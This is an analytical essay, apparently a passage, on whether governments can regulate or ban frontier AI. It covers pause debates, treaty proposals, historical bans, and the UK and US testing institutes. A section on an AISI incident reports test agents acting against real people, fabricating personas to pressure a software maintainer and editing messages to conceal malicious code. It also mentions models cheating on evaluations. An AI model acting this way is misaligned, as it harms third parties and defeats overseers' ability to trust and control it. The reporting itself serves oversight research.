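The best-known failure was on pandemics. Gabe Bankman-Fried founded Guarding Against Pandemics to lobby for President Biden's $30 billion preparedness plan. His brother Sam, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a prominent effective altruist, paid for the group, according to The American Prospect. The proposal shrank as Democrats tried to fit it into a larger spending bill:

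- **August 2021:** Democrats consider giving as little as $5 billion, according to The Hill's *Democrats consider scaling back new funds to fight next pandemic*.
- **September 2021:** The White House asks for $15 billion as a first payment towards $65 billion.
- **Autumn 2021:** The bill contains $10 billion, according to The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*. Fox News' *Biden's Build Back Better plan calls for 185 times more spending* counts only $3 billion.
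- **March 2022:** The White House (2022) makes a new request, for $88.2 billion over five years.
- **August 2022:** The bill becomes law as the Inflation Reduction Act, without the preparedness money.

Congress did not approve the $88.2 billion either. Its 2024 budget strengthened some preparedness programmes but also took back $4.3 billion of COVID-19 funding, according to Axios (2024). Coefficient Giving, which had also paid for preparedness advocacy, lists this work among its disappointments.

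Effective altruists also tried to get one of their own elected to Congress. In May 2022 Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy and campaigned on preventing pandemics, ran in a Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon. A political group funded by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million on the race, or roughly $800 for each of the 13,000 votes Flynn received. He got about 18% of the vote, half as much as the winner, Andrea Salinas. Critics used the outside money as an argument against him.

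These efforts were short for political campaigns. One commenter on Soares's post wrote that activists outside effective altruism normally expect a major law to take six to ten years. The commenter cited Arnold Ventures, a foundation that spent eight years and $100 million campaigning to let Medicare negotiate drug prices. That reform passed in the Inflation Reduction Act. Guarding Against Pandemics had been working for only about two years when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

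Another participant, based in Britain, came away from the pandemic with the opposite impression from Soares. To this participant, influencing policy had seemed easy, effective and neglected, and it was disappointing that so few people were trying. This is one person's account, and officials might have made the same decisions anyway. But a difference between the countries is plausible, because a British minister with a parliamentary majority can often adopt a good proposal without much bargaining, while the $30 billion had to compete with every other Democratic priority in an evenly divided Senate. A reader also pointed out that nobody in the discussion had listed the campaigns that made up the "valiant effort" Soares described, which makes it hard to know what failed.

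### Failing and doing harm

Open Philanthropy was much more cautious about AI policy in the same years, although it thought the stakes were higher. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) explains that the funder often could not tell whether a policy would help even if governments adopted it. For example, stricter rules in the United States and Europe might make AI safer or move its development to countries with lower standards. The funder called this "sign uncertainty", because the effect could be positive or negative.

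Its numerical example compares two $1 million grants. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so it is worth 40 units on average. The second has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so it is worth 20 units on average, and each unit costs $50,000 instead of $25,000.

A risk of harm matters more when success is unlikely. A grant with a 10% chance of doing 1,000 units of good is worth 100 units on average, even though it will probably achieve nothing. If it also has a 10% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, it is worth nothing on average. A funder that accepts a 90% chance of failure can therefore have good reason to refuse a grant that is much more likely to succeed but could also do harm.

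The lack of an early push for AI laws is weak evidence that the funder thought governments were incompetent. It paid for research, training and advice to officials, partly to find out which policies to support. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, describes how this changed as AI advanced and evidence of its dangers accumulated. By 2025 the funder saw value in some proposals for mandatory safety practices. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum instead argued that the funder emphasized research because the people choosing AI safety grants were mostly researchers themselves.

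AI and the other subjects differed less than the funder's reasoning might imply. Low interest rates can cause inflation, and shorter prison sentences could increase crime. But people had studied both for decades, and a central bank can raise rates again within months.

### How much credit do outsiders deserve?

Coefficient Giving's *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* found many claims of success but no systematic study of a large number of campaigns, and the largest claims were usually the hardest to check. Funders also choose which successes to advertise. Housing is now one of Coefficient Giving's favourite examples, while its immigration programme gets much less attention.

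The funder's model for AI policy, the Nunn–Lugar programme on Soviet weapons, has the same problem. Two foundations paid for research on the danger of loose warheads. Ash Carter, one of the researchers, presented the findings to Senators Nunn and Lugar, and within about a month the senators had built support for the programme. Nunn said the report had an "astounding effect". But the senators and their staff were already working on a similar plan, so the report may only have improved the programme or sped it up.

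Housing campaigners also had allies that other causes lacked, because high rents hurt millions of voters every month and builders profit from looser rules. Pandemic preparedness had few such allies, partly because the people it would save could not know in advance that it would save them.

The housing laws are good evidence against the claim that outsiders cannot influence governments, but not against Bensinger's narrower argument that AI would require some government to perform better than any government ever had. California was adopting a kind of reform that had already worked elsewhere, since Auckland, New Zealand, had allowed denser housing across most of the city in 2016.

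## Is it easier for governments to ban AI than to regulate it?

Some people who fear AI think even a clumsy government can ban it. Detailed safety rules require officials to choose tests, interpret the results and keep up with a fast-moving industry. A simple ban with a clear boundary only requires them to notice violations and stop them, so a government that failed to organise COVID-19 testing might still be able to close a data centre.

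### Krueger's case for stopping

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, made this argument in the spring of 2026 in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*. By "stopping" he means an international treaty to dismantle the industry that makes advanced AI chips. He claims such a treaty would reduce the risk to an acceptable level more easily than any other kind of rule. He thinks the main obstacle to serious rules, apart from politics, is competition between countries, so he imagines an agreement between the United States and China and asks what could break it.

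If the treaty permitted some AI work, the United States and China would first have to monitor each other's hardware to be sure that the other wasn't using many chips for forbidden work. Factories would keep making chips, and if an American shipment disappeared, China would have to trust that the Americans had lost it. The treaty could allow existing models and forbid further training, but people could still make those models more powerful by giving them better tools. Inspectors could try to approve each user request, but a user could split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces.

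If the treaty allows new models, the two countries must also agree on what counts as safe. No set of tests can show that a model won't "go rogue", and a developer can design a model to fool particular tests. Each country would also favour the tests that suited its own AI.

Finally, Krueger considers how long the other side would have to respond if one country broke the agreement:

| What the violator still has to do | Time to respond |
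|---|---|
| Adjust an existing model, or use it in a forbidden way | Days, or even seconds |
| Train a more powerful model on existing chips | Months |
| Rebuild the industry that makes the chips | Probably years |

With years to respond, other countries could negotiate. With days, they might feel they had to attack.

This is a good argument for preferring a world without AI chips, but to get there, countries would have to find and count every existing chip, which is the monitoring problem Krueger wants to avoid. A total ban also makes cheating more rewarding. A country with 1% of the world's AI chips would be far behind the leaders today, but if it secretly kept those chips while all the others destroyed theirs, it would be the only AI power.

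Krueger sets aside the difficulty of getting governments to sign. A LessWrong reader objected that breaking a treaty is a political decision too, so it seemed arbitrary to count the risk of that and ignore the difficulty of signing. Krueger answered that he was imagining a magic wand that could get any policy adopted but couldn't control how people behaved afterwards. That is a reasonable way to compare how well two policies would work, but deciding which to campaign for also depends on how likely each is to be adopted. If a ban had a 5% chance of adoption and an 80% chance of working once adopted, it would have a 4% chance of preventing disaster. Safety rules with a 40% chance of adoption and a 20% chance of working would have an 8% chance.

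David Manheim thought Krueger was starting an unnecessary dispute. In *Treaties, regulations and research can be complements*, he argues that domestic law should deal with harms such as fraud and discrimination, while only treaties can deal with a race between countries. Krueger replied that he mostly agreed, and that stopping AI development would leave each country freer to regulate as it liked without fear of falling behind. Koonin (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Regulating AI Development* but is more pessimistic. He considers it broadly feasible to regulate AI use within a country, but sees structural obstacles to regulating frontier AI development.

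Whether a treaty would last depends partly on whether each country would want to cheat. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives an example in which the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if both go slowly. You have reason to race if the rival is racing, but if the rival is holding back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, so you would probably hold back too. Both racing and mutual restraint are therefore stable, and each country mainly needs to be confident about what the other is doing. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, admits that this reasoning fails if either government doesn't believe in the danger.

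### Did COVID-19 show that governments are too cautious?

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed how governments would react to AGI. Yudkowsky thought they most likely wouldn't react at all before anyone died. If they did react, he expected "a flabbergasting level of incompetence", and gave the example of the FDA stopping hospitals from using their own COVID-19 tests. Ngo suggested that the same events could instead show that governments will restrict new technology, and accept enormous losses, to avoid even a small risk of great harm.

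Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. He said the hospitals' tests used well-established methods, and the FDA's caution did far more harm than a few wrong results would have. He argued that a government so wary of new technology would also have banned gain-of-function research. Ngo then asked what could have led anyone to predict such severe lockdowns. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't predicted them and had expected the virus to spread through everybody.

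Ngo was objecting that Yudkowsky picked only the pessimistic interpretations, not forecasting that governments would restrict AI. He later pointed to nuclear power, vaccines and genetic engineering as other technologies that had met strong resistance. Denmark's rejection of the AstraZeneca vaccine fits Ngo's description well, but governments also spent billions on mRNA vaccines, which were newer than the hospitals' tests. The pandemic is decent evidence that officials will sometimes forbid things even when the losses are large, but it gives little reason to expect them to choose the most dangerous things.

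The United States has since given Ngo a better example by ordering Anthropic, on 12 June 2026, to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all customers. DW reports that the government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Liron Shapira said the government had acted "like a clown show", but he was pleased because he thought the ban had proved that AI can be paused.

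The order supports the idea that a crude ban can work when detailed rules are missing, since one letter shut down two leading products within about a day. But it applied to a single American company that chose to obey, and it restricted the use of finished models without stopping anyone from training new ones.

### Would an FDA for AI be a good thing?

Scott Alexander had written that the FDA was much too strict, but in *Pause For Thought* (2023) he argued that similar strictness could be useful for AI. Regulation, he wrote, "fails in a predictable direction", usually preventing bad things but also preventing good ones. American medicines are mostly safe, although by his estimate hundreds of thousands of people die because of delays. San Francisco avoids bad buildings by approving few buildings of any kind. He would welcome a regulator like this for AI if the technology might destroy the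 world, though he would find it maddening if the worst danger were spam.

This is consistent with his criticism of the FDA. He objected that the agency's delays killed more people than they saved, but that balance changes if a wrong approval could kill everyone. An agency that wrongly rejects a safe AI system can approve it a year later, and one that approves a bad drug can withdraw it, but nobody could withdraw an AI system that had taken control.

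Still, a fifty-year delay may not be worthwhile even if a one-year delay is. If advanced AI could prevent 30 million deaths a year, delaying it for fifty years would result in 1.5 billion deaths. To save lives on average, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 19 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for a one-year delay. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, so even eliminating that risk would barely justify a fifty-year delay. People who also count future generations could justify a much longer one. Alexander worried about never getting AI, because he thought a world without it had at least an even chance of catastrophe or serious decline within a century.

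His prediction about how regulators fail is more doubtful. He oversimplified the history of nuclear power when he wrote that the United States had had no major nuclear accident since it created its current regulator in 1975. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, though it released little radiation. Some regulators also fail by being too lenient. American aviation officials left much of the safety review of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and 346 people died in two crashes. The FDA let dozens of bad antibody tests onto the market in 2020.

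An AI regulator's incentives might also differ from the FDA's. An official who blocked a new AI model would immediately anger a rich company, its customers and perhaps the military, and if the decision prevented a catastrophe, nobody would know. Those incentives may make the regulator lenient. Critics of the FDA can want strict limits on AI without contradicting themselves, but they shouldn't assume that an AI agency would be strict just because the FDA is.

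### The 2023 pause debate

Alexander was writing about a debate that the Effective Altruism Forum had held in September 2023. Earlier that year, thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. All the participants in the debate thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause should be and whether it would help. Alexander sorted their views into five groups:

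| Position | What would happen | A common objection |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Companies stop for about six months | They then resume with better chips and little else changed |
| Surgical pause | The leading companies stop just before AI becomes dangerous | Nobody may recognise the moment |
| Regulatory pause | Companies stop until an agency can check new models | A deceptive AI system could fool the agency |
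| Total stop | Governments ban frontier AI for as long as they can | People may eventually be able to train it on a laptop |
| No pause | Companies continue | Safety research may not keep up |

The organisers could not find anyone to defend the simple pause, which was the bluntest proposal and the one the letter called for. People had signed the letter to show support for various other policies.

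Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would make AI more dangerous. Researchers learn to make AI safe by testing their ideas on real models, so freezing the models would slow safety research too. Chips would keep improving during the pause. If their performance for a given price doubles every two and a half years, it will be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty. Companies could use all of that improvement as soon as the pause ended, so AI would advance suddenly instead of gradually. Belrose also expected the researchers who cared least about safety to join companies in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely.

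Krueger's treaty would avoid the sudden jump because it would also stop progress in chips, but it would make the first problem worse. Carlsmith points out that the most extreme bans leave little room for the safety research that a pause is supposed to allow time for.

Belrose and another participant, Matthew Barnett, also feared that a lasting worldwide ban would require something like a global police state. Alexander thought it more likely that governments would fail to sign a treaty or fail to enforce it. He noted that California had almost banned new housing without a police state, which people a century ago would have found hard to believe. Barnett replied that a housing ban can have exceptions, but a ban on AI in the United States achieves little if people can train the same model in Switzerland. This is a serious problem for the comparison with over-cautious agencies such as the FDA,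 because a national ban can keep Americans from taking a drug sold in Europe but can't protect them from a dangerous AI system built there.

### Could government involvement make AI more dangerous?

In 2024 a LessWrong writer used public choice theory to argue against AI regulation of any kind. The writer argued that most of the people AI might kill live in other countries or in the future, so they can't vote for the officials who decide. Those officials also have strong reasons to want AI for their armies and to protect well-organised groups such as copyright holders. The writer's main example was nuclear technology, where governments held back civilian power stations while building enough bombs to threaten everyone.

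The writer warned that even successful campaigners can't control what happens to their laws. In 1970, the American environmental movement won a powerful law that makes agencies study a project's effects before approving it. Oil and gas companies later obtained exemptions that solar and wind companies lack, so the law now slows the switch to clean energy.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had put the chance of sensible government action on AI at perhaps 10%, replied that supporters of regulation knew all this. He said that regulation often goes badly but a future without it looked even worse, and compared it to risky surgery, which people accept when a patient will probably die without it. Another reader thought this reasoning was dangerous, because someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% has much more to lose from a bad law than someone who puts it at 80%, so the two may not be natural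 allies.

Kokotajlo did not want more regulation in general. At a minimum, he wanted companies to report what their most advanced internal systems could do and publish their reasons for thinking them safe. He would have been happy with a pause but thought the companies were too powerful to allow one, and he considered some other policies both better and easier to pass. For him, the main appeal of a pause was its simplicity, because companies find it harder to twist a simple rule to their advantage. A government that distrusts its regulators would have good reason to choose such a rule. But a ban would not address the writer's main fear, because a government can exempt its military from a ban as easily as from a regulation.

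### A ban needs definitions too

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer, also disputes the claim that bans are simple. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), she criticises proposals to ban any AI that might lead to human extinction, because a court couldn't be sure that a system met that definition until humans were extinct. She wants the law to name measurable warning signs, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help, and to punish companies whose systems show them, even if no harm follows.

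Without such work, Hernandez expects lawmakers to limit something easy to count, probably the computing power used in training, and companies' lawyers to find ways around the limit. If the limit never changes and better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two thirds each year, then after three years a company could legally train a model that would have needed 27 times the limit when the law took effect.

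Few people seem to have worked on these details early on. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like* (2024), the LessWrong writer TsviBT reports asking five to ten people, some with policy experience, what a law against AGI might look like, and finding that none had thought about it. TsviBT wondered whether a vague definition would matter, since courts interpret vague words all the time. Hernandez answered that society can survive a few wrong verdicts about murder but might not survive one about AGI.

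Others doubt that governments need simple rules. In the 2023 debate, an anonymous researcher at a major AI company argued for a conditional pause, in which companies would have to stop once tests showed that their models had certain dangerous abilities. The researcher thought this would be only slightly harder to explain than an immediate halt, and noted that governments routinely enforce far more complicated rules.

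Alexander later gave an example in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), which defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to track AI chips together. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and submit to inspections, much as makers and sellers of Xanax, an addictive anxiety drug, do in the United States. The Xanax rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but a month's supply still costs only about $14. Alexander guessed that Plan A would move the chip industry from about average in regulatory burden to roughly the most burdened 5% of American industries.

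The length of an AI law matters less than whether officials have to judge the safety of the AI itself. Governments can manage a lot of paperwork, and an inspector can count pills or chips without understanding how they work, but deciding whether a new model is safe requires knowledge that nobody has yet. A clumsy government would therefore do best with rules about things it can count, such as the chip rules that both Krueger's ban and Plan A rely on.

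### Bans that held and bans that failed

People on both sides appealed to history. Manheim cited the bans on ozone-damaging CFCs and on human cloning, while others pointed to the spread of nuclear weapons. The cases people mention are not a fair sample, but comparing them is still useful.

| Ban | Result | Demand for the banned thing | Could others detect cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, from 1987 | Production almost ended | Low once there were substitutes | Yes, from air samples |
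| Human cloning, from the 1990s | No confirmed births | Very low | Sometimes |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1963 | The three original members complied | Moderate, as they could test underground | Yes |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | The Soviet Union cheated for almost two decades | Low in most countries | Rarely |
| Alcohol in the United States, 1920–33 | Widespread evasion, then repeal | Very high | Often, but there were too many offenders |

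Simple rules do not explain why these bans succeeded. The treaty on biological weapons is short and close to absolute, but it has no inspectors and sets no measurable limits. It forbids germs and toxins in types and amounts that have no peaceful justification, but violators can often claim one because vaccine laboratories need much of the same equipment as weapons laboratories. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military site in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

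The CFC agreement, by contrast, was a complicated ban that worked because it was also a good regulation. It began with a plan to halve consumption, gave poorer countries extra time and money, exempted some essential uses such as inhalers, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Governments tightened it several times as substitutes improved. The few large companies that made CFCs could sell the substitutes, so they had less reason to resist. When emissions of one banned gas rose after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

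The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to check for them. France and China did not join, and France kept testing above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. Human cloning was easier to prevent because hardly anyone wanted it. Dolly the sheep had also taken 277 attempts, and few parents or doctors would accept such odds. The United States has never passed a national ban, so laws are probably only part of the reason cloning was prevented. A related prohibition failed in 2018, when a Chinese scientist, who later went to prison, announced the birth of gene-edited babies.

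Alcohol was the hardest to suppress because millions of people wanted it and anyone with sugar and yeast could make it. Even this ban needed a definition, which set the limit at 0.5% alcohol, and exceptions such as prescription whiskey. Doctors wrote millions of these prescriptions. Economists estimate that drinking fell by about 70% at first but soon recovered to 60–70% of its earlier level. A 30–40% reduction would be respectable for a public health policy but disastrous for a ban that has to work every time.

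Like alcohol, AI is in strong demand, but for now only a few organisations can make the most powerful models. Plan A estimates that training one on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and the largest successful attempt to train a model on scattered machines reached about 0.1% of frontier scale. Officials could therefore probably detect most forbidden training today, though this will get harder as methods improve.

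The slow spread of nuclear weapons is still the best precedent for limiting something that many governments badly want, but the superpowers that helped enforce the limit kept their own bombs. An AI agreement that similarly exempted the leading powers might be easier to enforce, but the most dangerous work would continue.

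## What have governments done about frontier AI since 2023?

No major government has banned frontier AI, but several have learned to test it. Britain started first, and its AI Safety Institute (AISI) now has a public record long enough to compare with what the pessimists expected.

In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right." That was nearly true of the British government. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), the department in charge of technology had only one frontier AI researcher among about 1,500 civil servants that June. He had three years' experience and had put his doctorate on hold to take the job.

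### From one researcher to a hundred

- **April 2023:** The government commits £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems trained on huge amounts of data, such as the one behind ChatGPT.
- **18 June 2023:** It announces that Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-writes a yearly report on AI, will lead the taskforce.
- **7 September 2023:** After 11 weeks of hiring, the body becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce.
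- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain holds the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, sign a declaration on the risks of AI. Nine companies agree to let governments test their next models before and after release. The government turns the taskforce into a longer-term body, AISI.
- **14 February 2025:** AISI changes its name to the AI Security Institute.

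The taskforce first measured its growth by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The figures below come from its own reports, including Hogarth's *Second progress report* (2023) and *Third progress report* (2024), and AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The last one is from AISI's website.

| | Technical staff | Combined years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
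| September 2023 | – | Over 50 |
| October 2023 | – | 150 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | – |
| 2026 | Over 100 | – |

Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reports that recruiting was the hardest part because AI companies offered far more money and prestige. In July 2023 one candidate told Hogarth that the taskforce might hire some good people, but probably never anyone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director about six months later.

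Some of the new recruits and advisers came from the circles that had doubted governments most, which seems to weaken the argument that outsiders can't influence government. Paul Christiano, who had become less hopeful about humanity's response to AI because of COVID-19, joined the advisory board. David Krueger, who now wants a treaty to dismantle the AI chip industry, helped plan the research for six months.

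### What Britain copied from its vaccine programme

The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* says the new body would have the "same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. Like Kate Bingham, who chaired the Vaccine Taskforce, Hogarth was an investor from outside the civil service. He reported to the prime minister, though also to the technology secretary, and could make decisions without waiting for the usual approvals. He had to agree to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models. The civil servant who ran the AI taskforce day to day had led the Cabinet Office's COVID-19 strategy team in the first year of the pandemic.

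The taskforce's freedom had limits, since its spending still had to pass the normal Treasury controls and the department's most senior official was accountable for the money. Hogarth later mentioned the "difficulties and bureaucracy" his team had overcome but did not describe them.

A more important difference was bargaining power. Bingham could offer enormous orders to drug companies that needed a buyer. Hogarth had little that AI companies needed, so he depended on their goodwill. But the government disbanded the Vaccine Taskforce after the emergency, while AISI survived a change of governing party in 2024 and kept growing.

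### What AISI has produced

*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models by December 2025. Working with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks, AISI had found dozens of weaknesses in the companies' safeguards, including new "universal jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. AISI says it helped to fix some of these weaknesses. It also gave away its testing software, which other governments and companies now use.

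That month AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, slightly more than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

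AISI also publishes more often. Its blog lists about two dozen items for 2024 and about 40 for the first ten months of 2026. Some only announce partnerships, but many report test results directly relevant to policy. For example, AISI found in 2026 that the best openly available models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap is a rough estimate of how long a government could restrict access to a dangerous closed model before anyone could download something similar.

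AISI has worked with its American counterpart since 2024, when the two tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. They can now work quickly. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July. The two institutes published the results of their joint test on 23 July.

They gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network to attack, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI (2026), the American institute, reports these results:

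| | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Software flaws used to take full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was well behind, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting it. The network had no defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack. This answer came within a week, whereas the US government took most of February 2020 to learn how few laboratories could use its virus test.

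### AISI's own accident

On 28 July 2026, five days after those results, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Some of the AI agents in a hacking test had started acting against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the incident.

AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the companies' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them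 look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

One in five runs is a high rate, but the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI also set up some runs wrongly, so the agent thought it could not solve the task by permitted means. It is unclear when the agents understood that their targets were real.

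AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert. But it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access "quickly enough as capabilities advanced." This is uncomfortably similar to what happened in the pandemic, because AISI was supposed to warn others about fast-improving models but had relied on a judgment made for weaker ones. Seven months earlier, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* had said that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

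AISI responded better than it had prepared. It published its mistakes, asked METR, an independent testing organisation, to review them, and began tightening internet access. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

### Testing without power

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) can't stop a release or make a company hand over a model. It gets access through voluntary agreements. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that AISI is not a regulator, has no responsibility for release decisions and won't declare any system safe. It also says that tests alone are "not sufficient" to make AI safe.

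For example, two governments knew within a week that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model would help with hacking, but neither government's institute had any authority over whether Moonshot released it for public download.

Test results can also be wrong. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. In another study, it found that agents look more capable when testers let them use more computing power, so a low score may only mean the tester stopped too early. Low scores are therefore weaker evidence about a model's abilities than high scores are.

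Britain has left the rest to existing regulators, who deal with AI in their own fields. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) defends this as more flexible than "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules". If AISI found a model too dangerous to release, it could warn the company and ministers, but somebody else would have to act.

### The United States returns to voluntary review

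The Biden administration created an American AI Safety Institute in 2023 and required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the requirement on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI tests whether models can help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with the main developers.

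CAISI's work deserves a stronger legal basis than it has. An administration could close the center without asking Congress, because no law establishes it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 to write CAISI into law.

Trump backed away from an order on AI testing in May 2026 because of concerns about regulation, then signed one on 2 June, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up this process:

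1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early.

Trump's AI order bars the use of its provisions to create a compulsory licence. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that the order closely resembles the Biden rule, except that companies can now decline the review.

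Officials had 60 days to work out the details and finished at about the deadline, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. That is quick for Washington, but the result was hard to judge because the White House had still not published the framework more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so outsiders cannot catch its errors. The paper suggests that research centres that already do secret work for the Defense Department could check the tests.

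Although their approach was voluntary, American officials could act very quickly against a company when they wanted to. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration forced Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two best models. But officials had no settled rule for when to take such action.

### The European Union has the law

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, eight months before Ozzie Gooen's forum post about governments' lack of interest in AGI. But the first draft was about particular uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, and had almost nothing to say about general-purpose models. Lawmakers added rules for those after ChatGPT appeared. The Act takes effect in stages:

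- **August 2024:** The Act becomes law.
- **February 2025:** Bans on a few uses begin, including some kinds of social scoring.
- **August 2025:** Developers of the most powerful new models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.
- **August 2026:** The Commission can enforce those duties. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more, and order it to withdraw a model from the European market.
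- **August 2027:** Models that were already on sale in August 2025 must comply.

The best-known delay affects a different part of the law. Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, were due in August 2026, but technical standards were late and companies complained about the burden. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. This supports the view that governments struggle with detailed regulation. The duties for frontier models began on time, though no one could fine companies for ignoring them until a year later.

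In the spring of 2026, no government in Europe had plenty of both legal power and technical skill. The Commission has much more legal power than AISI because it can compel a company to cooperate, but AISI got access to an important model first. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and AISI published its evaluation that month. The Commission did not confirm until 1 June that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic for access.

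### Which predictions failed?

The arguments of sceptics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Charles Guthmann imply several predictions, though nobody in 2022 wrote a full list of them.

| Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governments will ignore frontier AI until there is a disaster | Wrong. Britain funded its taskforce in April 2023 |
| Leading researchers won't work for a government | Wrong in Britain |
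| Officials won't be able to understand the latest models | Mostly wrong, though AISI was slow to adapt its own security |
| Companies won't let officials examine unreleased models | Mostly wrong, but they can still refuse in Britain and the United States |
| Governments won't stop companies from building more dangerous models | Right so far |

The first four matter because several people in the 2021 forum discussion had assumed that officials' ignorance would last. Britain remedied that ignorance in less than a year, spending a small fraction of what it spent on vaccines.

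A sceptic can fairly answer that these were the easy ones. AISI costs little, and companies have reasons to welcome it, since it finds their mistakes for free and a good result reassures customers. Nate Soares predicted that governments would fail to do what the problem requires, and he could still be right even though they have hired excellent people to describe it. The two slowdowns at leading companies in autumn 2026 were the companies' own decisions.

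### The new Congress

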